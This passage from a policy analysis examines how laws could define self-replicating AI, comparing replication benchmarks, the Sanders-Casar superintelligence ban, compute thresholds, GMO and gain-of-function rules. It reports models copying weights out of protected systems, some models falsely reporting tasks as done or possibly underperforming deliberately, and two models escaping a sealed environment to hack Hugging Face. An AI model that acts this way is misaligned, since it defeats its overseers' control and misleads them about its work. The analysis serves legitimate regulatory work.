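| Raizada and colleagues | September 2025 | Its own code or program file, in some tasks | One per task | 26 of 40 attempts succeeded |

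These figures all describe old models. The best model in *RepliBench* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It scored above 50% on the hardest variants in nine of the 20 task families. The models could rent servers, write self-propagating programs and copy weights out of lightly protected systems. They struggled to pass identity checks, get past realistic defences around the weights, and set up installations that kept running for a long time.

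The results are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do. UK AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially with new image generators, some of which came out soon after its tests. In the Fudan experiment, success rose with a model's general ability (the correlation was about 0.69), and general ability has risen a great deal since. Developers have since replaced the systems behind the 2025 failures, so a drafter who relied on those failures would be describing older systems.

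The SOCK results also show that a poorly chosen score can distort a legal definition. Raizada and colleagues combine success, speed, stealth and economy in an "R-score" out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five, but it was slow and exceeded its resource budget, so it scored 7.58, the lowest of the eight models. A statute covering systems that score at least 50 would include Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

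An agent can pass two of the five SOCK tasks without copying itself, by starting or scheduling a harmless program. GPT-5 failed three tasks, while GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, failed none. These results don't look like a ranking of ability. Refusals may explain part of the difference, since one task asks for a hidden process and models with safety training might refuse.

In UK AISI's tests, some models reported finishing a task without having done anything. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped a step that seemed ethically dubious. Refusals are somewhat reassuring when the developer hosts the model, but much less so when the weights are open, because users can train them away. Testers should therefore remove the refusals from an open-weight model before applying the legal test.

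Test results also depend on the agent software. The Fudan team's software made the model write down what it understood, what it lacked and its next three steps before each action. The researchers suspect that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found less ability in earlier tests partly because the tests did not draw out what the models could do. A developer that wants to stay outside a restriction has a reason to test with weak agent software, so the regulator or an independent tester should choose the software.

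### How many failures show that a system cannot replicate

A single confirmed success proves that a system can replicate under the conditions of the test. Failures prove much less. If a system succeeds with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that succeeds in 5% of trials has about a 36% chance of failing 20 in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With ten trials, the number in the Fudan study, the chance is about 60%. At the 95% confidence level, ten straight failures do not rule out a true success rate as high as 26%. The 21 systems that never succeeded in that study may therefore include several that would occasionally succeed.

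To rule out a success rate of p or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs n failures in a row, where n is large enough to bring (1 − p)ⁿ below 0.05. That means 299 failures for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Running 299 attempts is feasible. The Fudan team allowed its larger models two hours per attempt, so 299 attempts would take at most 598 hours of machine time, or about a day on 25 machines.

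A 1% success rate at self-copying may be too high to ignore. If an agent with that rate tries to copy itself in 1,000 runs, about ten should succeed, and the chance that none will is about 0.004%. The acceptable rate depends on how often the agent will try, which a laboratory can estimate for its own product but nobody can estimate for an open-weight model.

Pass marks can be more or less demanding than they sound. *RepliBench* reports a "pass@10" score, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For a single task, a score above 50% requires a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt. This measure suits self-propagation, where one success may be enough to start the spread, but it would not suit a product that has to work every time.

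Developers could also exploit chance. Suppose a law exempts any system that fails 299 trials in a row, and a system succeeds in 0.5% of trials. It has about a 22% chance of qualifying. If its developer can run the whole series ten times and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 92%. To prevent this, the law would have to count every trial, including those the developer doesn't submit.

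This arithmetic doesn't help if the agent fails on purpose, or if the test is easier or harder than real conditions. It also applies to only one version of the system, so testers have to restart the count whenever the system is fine-tuned or given a new tool.

Testing component tasks separately can sometimes save work. UK AISI argues that a model that fails any of the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, though one that passes them all may still fail at the whole process. A regulator could therefore exempt systems that clearly fail at a necessary step, but the exemption would be unsafe if a helpful person could do that step for the system.

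### The precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) relies heavily on capabilities, all of them broader than copying to a new machine. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's main definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". Applying the word "most" requires a list of domains to count. A model that beats people at 40 kinds of calculation but at no kind of social judgement might qualify if the list has 40 entries for mathematics, and fail if it has one. The result also depends heavily on whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field.

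Most of the argument has been about the second ban, on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and a company's internal use counts as deployment. The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. In the British bill, by contrast, precursor skills mainly trigger precautions.

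Because any one trait is enough, the broadest trait sets the scope. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a program that rewrites its own settings arguably modifies its own functions, though neither is a meaningful step towards superintelligence. A court might exclude such programs if it reads "could lead to" as a separate condition that each listed trait must meet in the particular case. If it instead reads the list as a finding by Congress that these traits always qualify, the words exclude nothing. If the six traits are only examples, "could lead to" might add others, such as the ability to write good software. A drafter should settle this by closing the list and stating how strong each trait must be.

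The hacking trait would probably cover an agent that breaks into computers to copy itself, but an agent that pays for its servers would be covered only if it displayed some other trait. The bill's ban on possession is unusual. It matters for models that are hard to recall because, unlike SB 1047's shutdown duty, it applies to every copy, including those that strangers downloaded before anyone discovered the trait. It also means that a student with an old model on a laptop could be breaking the law.

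The objection in Reason that the bill would outlaw existing AI rests on more than the trait about AI research, since the sponsors' press release also describes today's models as able to hack into computers. The article cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could dispute whether that is "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill doesn't qualify the word "automate", so it could apply even if the acceleration were modest.

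The objection is a strong reading of the text but a weaker reason to reject the bill, because a supporter may want to stop exactly those systems. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call. Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the aim as stopping companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Early traits are a sensible target for that aim, because regulators who wait for a system that can disempower humanity may no longer be able to enforce anything.

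Some current employees of AI companies agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks the present course will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

But such a broad ban fits poorly with the rest of the bill. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, and then require a charter for companies that build or sell such systems. If almost every advanced model displays a precursor trait, the department would have almost no companies to charter. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a statute so broadly that another part becomes pointless, so a judge might look for a narrower meaning of the traits. Developers would have to wait for that ruling while risking up to 20 years in prison.

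Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A developer can only test for a trait after training at least part of the model, and by then the developer has already developed and possesses the system. Whether the developer was reckless would depend on what it should have predicted. A capability-based definition works better for decisions to release a system or connect it to the internet, because testers can examine the finished system first.

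Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, raised a different objection on the day the sponsors announced the plan, one that better definitions would not resolve. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far, though he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports an AI agency.

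In the sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar proposed that the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This idea is useful for a capability-based rule, which should no longer restrict a developer that removes the capability. For a hosted model, the agency can be reasonably satisfied of the removal by repeating the test. For an open-weight model, fine-tuning may restore the capability, and earlier copies still have it.

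### Hacking tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export control officials have had to fix a capability-based definition that covered too much. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among more than 40 states about which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added controls on tools for "intrusion software". They defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

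The controls applied to programs that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They did not apply to the intrusion software itself, so a traveller carrying an infected laptop abroad would not be exporting a controlled item. But security testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, need much the same programs as spies. In May 2015, the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to apply the controls, and security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw.

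The United States went back to the other members, who narrowed the text in December 2017. They replaced "operation" with "command and control", which described an attacker's console better than it described ordinary testing tools. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and software that only installs updates with the owner's permission. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first definition.

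Most of the repair was exceptions based on purpose and permission, and the basic definition of intrusion software remained. An exception based on permission, which California's computer crime law also uses, would work fairly well for self-replicating AI. An exception based on purpose is more dangerous, because a researcher may release a self-propagating agent for an honest purpose, such as testing a network's defences, and the agent will still spread if it gets out. An exception for defensive work should therefore also require containment.

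The phrase "specially designed" does much to keep the Wassenaar definition narrow, but an AI law probably cannot use it because it would exclude the most capable models. Nobody specially designs a general-purpose model to hack or replicate, since it acquires those abilities along with the ability to program. Without the phrase, the law needs another way to exclude ordinary software, such as a high pass mark.

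### Replication in the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses much looser wording and has less need to be precise. It is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists capabilities for developers to consider when they look for systemic risks. One entry groups together a system's ability to replicate itself, improve itself and modify the environment in which it runs. Other entries include evading human oversight and automating AI research.

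The code does not define self-replication, specify what counts as a copy or set a pass mark. These omissions in a criminal ban would leave developers guessing about what was illegal. Under the code, however, a possible match mainly requires the developer to investigate, so a vague term can help by bringing borderline cases to the developer's attention. The code also asks developers to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluation and to guard against models that underperform deliberately, which addresses the weakness that UK AISI found in its own tests.

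The code leaves the choice of threshold largely to the developer. One company could count copying between two containers as self-replication, while another could apply the term only once its model can pay for servers and resist removal. Both could claim to have considered the capability. To compare their reports, a regulator would need both companies to use the same definition of a copy, the same agent software and the same number of trials.

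## Defining the class by how a system is made

A process-based definition can apply before a system exists, because it depends on facts that a developer knows in advance and usually records. Examples are the technique a plant breeder will use and the number of chips an AI company has rented. Suppose a company contracts for 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Together, the chips would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An official who has seen the contract can tell months ahead whether the model will probably cross a threshold at that level.

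Tests based on how something is made become outdated as people find new ways to make the same thing. AI thresholds are too recent to show this well, but the European Union has defined genetically modified organisms (GMOs) largely by technique since 1990, which gives a much longer record.

### Europe's lists of techniques

The EU's Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 law, defines a GMO as any organism, apart from humans, with genetic material that somebody has changed in a way that mating and natural recombination would not produce. Anyone who wants to release or sell one needs a risk assessment and permission. One list in the directive's annexes gives examples of techniques that count as genetic modification, such as inserting DNA prepared outside the organism. Another names techniques that do not count, including in vitro fertilisation. A third names techniques that modify genes but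 whose products are exempt from the directive, and its first entry is "mutagenesis".

In 2001 mutagenesis mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, came into wide use later. It can alter a plant's genes without adding any from another species, so it was unclear whether the exemption covered it. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations asked a French court to end France's exemption for mutagenesis and suspend herbicide-tolerant varieties made that way. The French government replied that mutations made by gene editing resemble spontaneous ones and that the alleged risks come from how farmers grow the crops.

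The French court referred the question to the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2018) held that every organism made by mutagenesis is a GMO, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a history of conventional use and a long safety record. The word "mutagenesis" did not settle which techniques were exempt, so the judges relied on an explanatory paragraph at the start of the directive and on the rule that courts read exceptions narrowly. They also reasoned that the newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, and could produce modified varieties much faster than older methods. The court's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that member states may still set their own rules for the exempt organisms.

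There is a good argument for this result. A technique that hardly anyone had used by 2001 could not have had a long safety record by then, and one of the directive's stated reasons for caution is that released organisms may reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects.

But the ruling also meant that a plant with a mutation from radiation was exempt, while a plant with identical DNA produced by gene editing needed full approval. European GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish products with identical DNA sequences. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on the breeder's records, which a breeder abroad might not keep or share.

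The ruling also left unclear what counts as one technique. Breeders had long applied certain chemicals to whole plants or seeds, and some now applied them to plant cells in a dish. In 2023 the court considered whether this was a new technique and held that the exemption still applied if the method had a long safety record in whole plants.

### Numerical limits for edited plants

The EU has since replaced part of this system with the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 26 June as Regulation 2026/1388, according to Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026). It entered into force on 16 July, but most of its provisions apply only from 17 July 2028, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing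 in plants* (2026). Until then, edited plants remain under the 2001 rules.

The regulation creates a "category 1" of edited plants, which the EU will treat almost like conventional ones. For a plant made by targeted mutagenesis, the main conditions are:

- Each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), though a deletion can have any length.
- No protein-coding sequence has more than three of these changes, leaving aside its non-coding parts.
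- The plant has no more than 20 changes per copy of its genome.
- The breeder does not intend the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

On a straightforward reading, the overall ceiling is 40 changes for barley, which has two copies of its genome, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six. Other conditions cover DNA that breeders insert from plants that could cross with the crop. An edited plant that fails the conditions stays under GMO law, but its risk assessment is more flexible.

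An official can apply the limits by counting the changes from sequence data, without assessing any risks, and has 30 working days to report. The European Commission can amend the limits only if it publishes evidence that they no longer reflect what happens in nature or conventional breeding.

However, the number of changes measures how closely a plant resembles a conventional one, which is only loosely related to how much harm the plant could do. Changing a single nucleotide can make some crops tolerate a herbicide, and careless use of tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds. The drafters therefore had to exclude herbicide-tolerant plants separately, regardless of how many changes they had.

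The new regulation covers plants made by two named groups of techniques, so Osborne Clarke is only partly right to describe the system as based on a plant's final genetic make-up instead of how it was made. A breeder who obtains the same herbicide tolerance by irradiating seeds is still outside the regulation. Animals and microorganisms also remain under the older legislation, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. A gene drive mosquito is therefore a GMO under the 2001 rules even if it has very few genetic changes.

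Under the regulation, the offspring of a category 1 plant keep its status if breeders produce them by conventional crossing, but anyone who edits the plant again needs a new verification. A similar rule for AI would let people copy an approved model freely and require a new check whenever somebody fine-tuned it.

### Canada's rule on novel traits

Canada has regulated new plants by their traits since 1996. The Plant Biosafety Office (2009) defined a "plant with novel traits" as one into which somebody has intentionally introduced a trait, by any method, if the trait is new to cultivated populations of that species in Canada and the plant could significantly harm the environment. A plant that meets only one of these conditions does not need authorisation under these rules.

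Canada's trait-based definition covers harmful traits that a list of techniques would miss. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) reports that it has assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, and that breeders developed over 25 of them by conventional methods. The EU directive would probably not have covered any of those conventionally bred plants.

The drawback is that breeders, who have a commercial interest in the answer, must judge whether a trait is new and whether its possible effect is significant. In 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency tried to reduce "subjective interpretation" by adding two fixed triggers. Plants that contain foreign DNA always need authorisation, and so do plants with a new, commercially viable tolerance to herbicides. The trigger for foreign DNA is close to a process test, since breeders normally insert such DNA by genetic engineering, but the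 agency still describes its oversight as based on a product's characteristics, "regardless of how it was developed". Canada added these clearer technical criteria while the EU moved towards looking at the finished plant.

| Plant | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide tolerance from irradiated seeds | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules | Authorisation if the tolerance is new |
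| The same mutation from gene editing | GMO rules | GMO rules, with a more flexible risk assessment | Authorisation if the tolerance is new |
| Herbicide tolerance from a bacterial gene | GMO rules | GMO rules | Authorisation |
| Drought tolerance from one small edit | GMO rules | Verification only | Authorisation if the trait is new and could significantly harm the environment |

### Counting the operations used in training

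AI laws that classify models by how they are made mainly use the amount of computing power spent on training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier AI laws of California and New York use a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ FLOP.

For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Total training compute is therefore about

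6 × N × D.

Take a model with 27 billion parameters and assume that its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is 58% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the American one. The developer would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. By the same formula, Qwen2.5-14B, which copied itself in the Fudan tests, took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train if Alibaba used all 18 trillion tokens it reports for that model family.

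A large model can also fall below both thresholds. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot reports training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone with a model file can count the model's parameters, but the file does not normally record how many tokens the developer trained the model on. If the developer is anonymous or will not cooperate, a regulator can only guess at the training compute. Regulators face a similar problem with gene-edited seed that arrives without records.

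Compute thresholds are easiest to defend as a first filter. Among models built in similar ways, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and training compute is very easy to calculate. A threshold can spare thousands of small developers from expensive tests and direct officials to the few models that most need examination. The EU AI Act largely uses its threshold this way. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

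This defence is convincing for a duty to test or report, but it does not justify using compute alone to decide what a ban covers, because a self-copying model can be small. It is also weaker for open weights, because the Commission might not designate a model until after people have downloaded it.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers have estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Cheaper chips would also push more companies' ordinary models over the threshold. The same threshold could therefore miss more of the dangerous models and cover more of the harmless ones.

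### Distillation, fine-tuning and computing after training

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, lets a developer get much of a large model's ability on a particular task at a small fraction of the cost. Suppose a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens of examples. At two operations per parameter, this takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on those examples takes another 1.6 × 10²³. Adding the smaller model's original training brings its total to about 6.4 × 10²⁴, still below both thresholds.

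The total stays low even though it includes the compute for writing the examples, which an explanatory paragraph of the EU AI Act says to count. It exceeds a threshold only if the compute for training the larger model is also counted. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. At an assumed $2 per hour for an H100 chip, the distillation in this example costs about $800,000, so the model would have been exempt.

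Fine-tuning needs even less computing power. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a million times less, and may be enough to remove the model's refusals. The EU's rule for edited plants is stricter, because any further edit requires a new verification. Applying that rule to every fine-tuned model would require an enormous number of checks, so a drafter might limit it to changes that affect safeguards or add the tools an agent needs to copy itself.

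Training thresholds also exclude the computing power used to run a model. An agent can often get better results by working longer, trying several approaches or dividing a task among many copies. If 10,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model each processed 100 tokens per second, they would use about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or nearly a third of the compute that trained it. None of this would count towards the threshold, even though a self-propagating agent gains computing power with every machine it reaches.

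Adding the computing power used to run a model to the total would not work, because a popular chatbot with modest abilities would eventually cross any threshold by answering so many questions. A limit on the computing power available to one agent for one task would make more sense, but officials could not check it in advance from the developer's records, and the reason for using a process test was to make such a check possible.

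### Federal drafts that use compute or its cost

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published this discussion draft in June. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other "substantial modification" by the same developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

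Two further conditions narrow the scope. A "frontier model" must also be a "foundation model", meaning that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. An agent trained only to break into computers and copy itself would not qualify, however much compute its training used. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue of more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A new company with no revenue could therefore fall outside the scope even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors, trained a very powerful model and published the weights.

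The definition of a frontier model is also partly circular, because it counts compute for a "substantial modification", which the draft defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Most changes in deployment also use hardly any training compute, so the term seems to belong to a different part of the bill.

Other definitions in the draft are more relevant to systems that escape. "Catastrophic risk" includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised copying of model weights out of the developer's possession and loss of control of a model. But both terms apply only to frontier models, so they leave out small ones.

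Such gaps matter more if states cannot fill them. The draft's most controversial feature is a three-year override of state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If the override covered state rules on smaller models, a narrow federal definition could leave those models without any rules for those three years.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran based the scope of their AI Kill Switch Act on cost. According to a news report republished by Lieu's office, the bill would require companies to report incidents and be able to shut down, throttle or suspend powerful systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. The bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed research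 environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

When chips get cheaper, a threshold set in dollars allows more computing power. Under the same assumptions as before, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 1.4 × 10²⁶ at $1. A developer could then train a model with nearly twice the compute and remain outside the law. The definition would also need to specify whether to count what the company paid or the market price of the computing power, since a company that owns its chips might report a much lower figure.

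### Suspending AI that builds AI

Other proposals would restrict how AI is developed, in particular the use of AI to build better AI. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a warning from Anthropic that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement. Republican Senator Jim Banks urged the Trump administration to account for that possibility in any voluntary federal testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems*, an automated summary of a Forbes column, mentions calls for a global pause and lawmakers' interest in new legislation, but names no bill. In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban would be narrower than the bill he and Sanders had introduced.

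Any such ban has to distinguish automated research from the software that AI developers use every day. That boundary was already unclear before modern chatbots existed. Google researchers reported in 2016 that they had trained one neural network to design others, and programs that search automatically for good training settings are older. The table takes two wordings discussed earlier, the offence in ControlAI's draft and the reported aim of Khanna's planned bill, and applies them literally to some common and less common practices.

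| Practice | AI does a substantial part of AI research without approval at each material stage (ControlAI) | A model recursively self-improves (Khanna) |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant suggests code and an engineer reviews every change | No | No |
| A program tries 1,000 training settings overnight and keeps the best | Unclear | Probably not |
| A model writes and grades the examples that train its successor | Unclear | Unclear |
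| Agents plan, run and judge experiments, and a person reads a weekly summary | Yes | Only if the results improve the same model |
| A model repeatedly retrains itself without review | Yes | Yes |

ControlAI's wording handles the clear cases well because it depends on whether a person approves the work. The uncertainty comes from the words "substantial" and "material". Engineers might disagree, for example, about whether choosing training settings is a routine detail or a central part of the research.

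Here too, approval can become a formality. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes a day to a company's training software, and ten engineers each spend eight hours reviewing them. Each change would get an average of 2.4 minutes. The engineers could approve every one and satisfy the wording without understanding what the new model would do.

Khanna's reported wording is easier to avoid because it depends on a model improving *itself*. A company could have two models design improvements to each other, so that both get better but neither improves itself. Training a successor from scratch might not count as self-improvement either, because the new model might share none of its predecessor's weights.

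A drafter could instead cover a development cycle in which AI systems choose what to change in a model, make the change and decide whether to keep it, with no person making any of those decisions before the next cycle starts. The definition would need an exception for searches within a range of settings that a person fixed in advance. It would then exclude code assistants and ordinary searches but cover pairs of models that improve each other. A company could still avoid it by having a person formally decide to keep each change, so the law might also require that person to record the reasons and the test results.

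Enforcement would depend on those records because inspectors can't tell from a finished model whether people or agents made the decisions in its development. Similarly, a plant's DNA may not show whether a breeder used radiation or gene editing. Inspectors could examine the logs of a few large companies, and employees could report violations. Inspectors would be unlikely to find someone who used an open-weight model for automated research on rented computers, although that person would have far less computing power than those companies.

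A suspension of automated AI research might delay agents that can spread on their own, but it would not define or cover them. An agent that makes unchanged copies of itself improves nothing, so it falls outside a ban on self-improvement. A more direct process test would cover anyone who trains a system on tasks that involve copying itself to new computers. Developers would know in advance whether the rule applied, and their training data would provide evidence of whether it did. Such a rule would still miss a general-purpose model that learned to copy itself from ordinary programming work, and it would need an exemption for safety testers who train such systems in sealed environments.

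## Defining the class by the harm it could cause

Rules about training methods and computing power both miss some systems that could spread on their own. A definition based on effects could cover them, because it depends on the damage rather than on how developers built the system. But someone then has to judge the damage, and the drafter has to decide whether that person considers harm that has happened, is likely or is merely possible.

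### Actual, likely and possible harm

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a stranger uses them to build an agent that spreads through hospital computers and disables them. The table compares three wordings that might cover the model.

| Wording | What the authorities must prove | Earliest time they can act | Main weakness if nobody can recall the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has caused serious harm" | The damage, and the model's part in it | After the hospitals lose their computers | The copies remain |
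| "Is likely to cause serious harm" | A probability, from tests and expert judgement | Before release | Misses rare disasters |
| "Could cause serious harm" | A believable route from the model to the damage | Before release, perhaps before training | Covers almost every capable model |

Actual harm gives a court the firmest evidence, but by then the court can award compensation without being able to retrieve the weights. Someone also has to connect the damage to the model, which is difficult if the agent deleted its logs or ran on a derivative of that model.

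A test of likely harm allows earlier action, but if "likely" means more probable than not, the test leaves out the disasters that worry legislators most. Suppose each of 50 releases has an independent 2% chance of leading to a disaster. None of the releases would meet the test, but the chance that at least one leads to a disaster is about 64%.

Defining the class by the harm a system "could cause" solves the timing problem by covering a very wide range of systems. For example, any model that writes good code could help somebody disable a hospital. The Convention on Biological Diversity's definition of geoengineering, which refers to a large scale that "may affect biodiversity", is just as broad, and so is the test of security damage in ControlAI's draft.

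Most existing rules use an intermediate standard of likelihood, such as "reasonably anticipated" or "substantial risk". US policy on gain-of-function research has used several such phrases since 2014.

### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes pathogens more dangerous, for example to learn which natural mutations health officials should watch for. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can spread without help, and nobody can recall it.

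The US government announced a pause in new funding on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at its own laboratories, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases MERS and SARS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air, according to the government's announcement. It applied to any influenza virus, including mild strains, according to official government answers about the pause.

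This definition combines a list of viruses with a predicted effect, and people disputed both. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that viruses mutate all the time, so it is hard to determine when a scientist should anticipate a more dangerous one. The government left that judgment to discussions between funding officers and individual researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause differently, as applying where "the intent of the research" is to make a virus more dangerous. That summary leaves out a scientist who expects that result without wanting it, whom the government's wording covers.

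The list caused a more serious dispute, which *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reconstructs from government emails. Its publisher, U.S. Right to Know, is an advocacy group critical of such research. In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit with an NIH grant, reported that its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had built two hybrid viruses from bat coronaviruses related to SARS. EcoHealth's director, Peter Daszak, argued that the pause did not apply because the hybrids were only "SARS-like" and an earlier study suggested they would not be more harmful. An NIH official agreed they were "technically not covered by the pause". NIH let the work continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew ten times as much as expected.

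One hybrid was later found to be far more infectious than its parent virus in mice with human genes, and at times it exceeded the limit. The government suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not promptly stopped the experiment and reported the result. The viruses in these experiments were too different from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

Richard Ebright, a critic of gain-of-function research, calls the officials' reading a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the pause. Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible, told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition. The words "SARS viruses" allow either reading, but the narrow one serves the pause's purpose poorly, because the danger depends on what a virus does rather than its name. A law that listed AI models by name would face the same dispute as soon as someone derived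 a new model from a listed one.

A wider list might not have changed the decision, though, because the officials would still have had to anticipate the effect, and they relied on the applicant's prediction. "Enhanced" also needs a baseline. The hybrid was more infectious than its parent, but that does not show it was more infectious than SARS.

### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

The pause ended in 2017, when a new review framework replaced it. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy with two categories, dual-use research of concern (work whose results somebody could misuse) and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The second category concerned pathogens "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people and likely to cause at least moderate disease. It covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to enhance such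 a pathogen in ways the policy listed, if the result might significantly threaten public health or national security.

That wording describes uncontrolled spread and does not depend on which virus the scientists started with, so it would probably have avoided the argument about "SARS-like" hybrids. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy sent more studies to special review but was narrower than the previous year's proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" in many ways than the old guidance.

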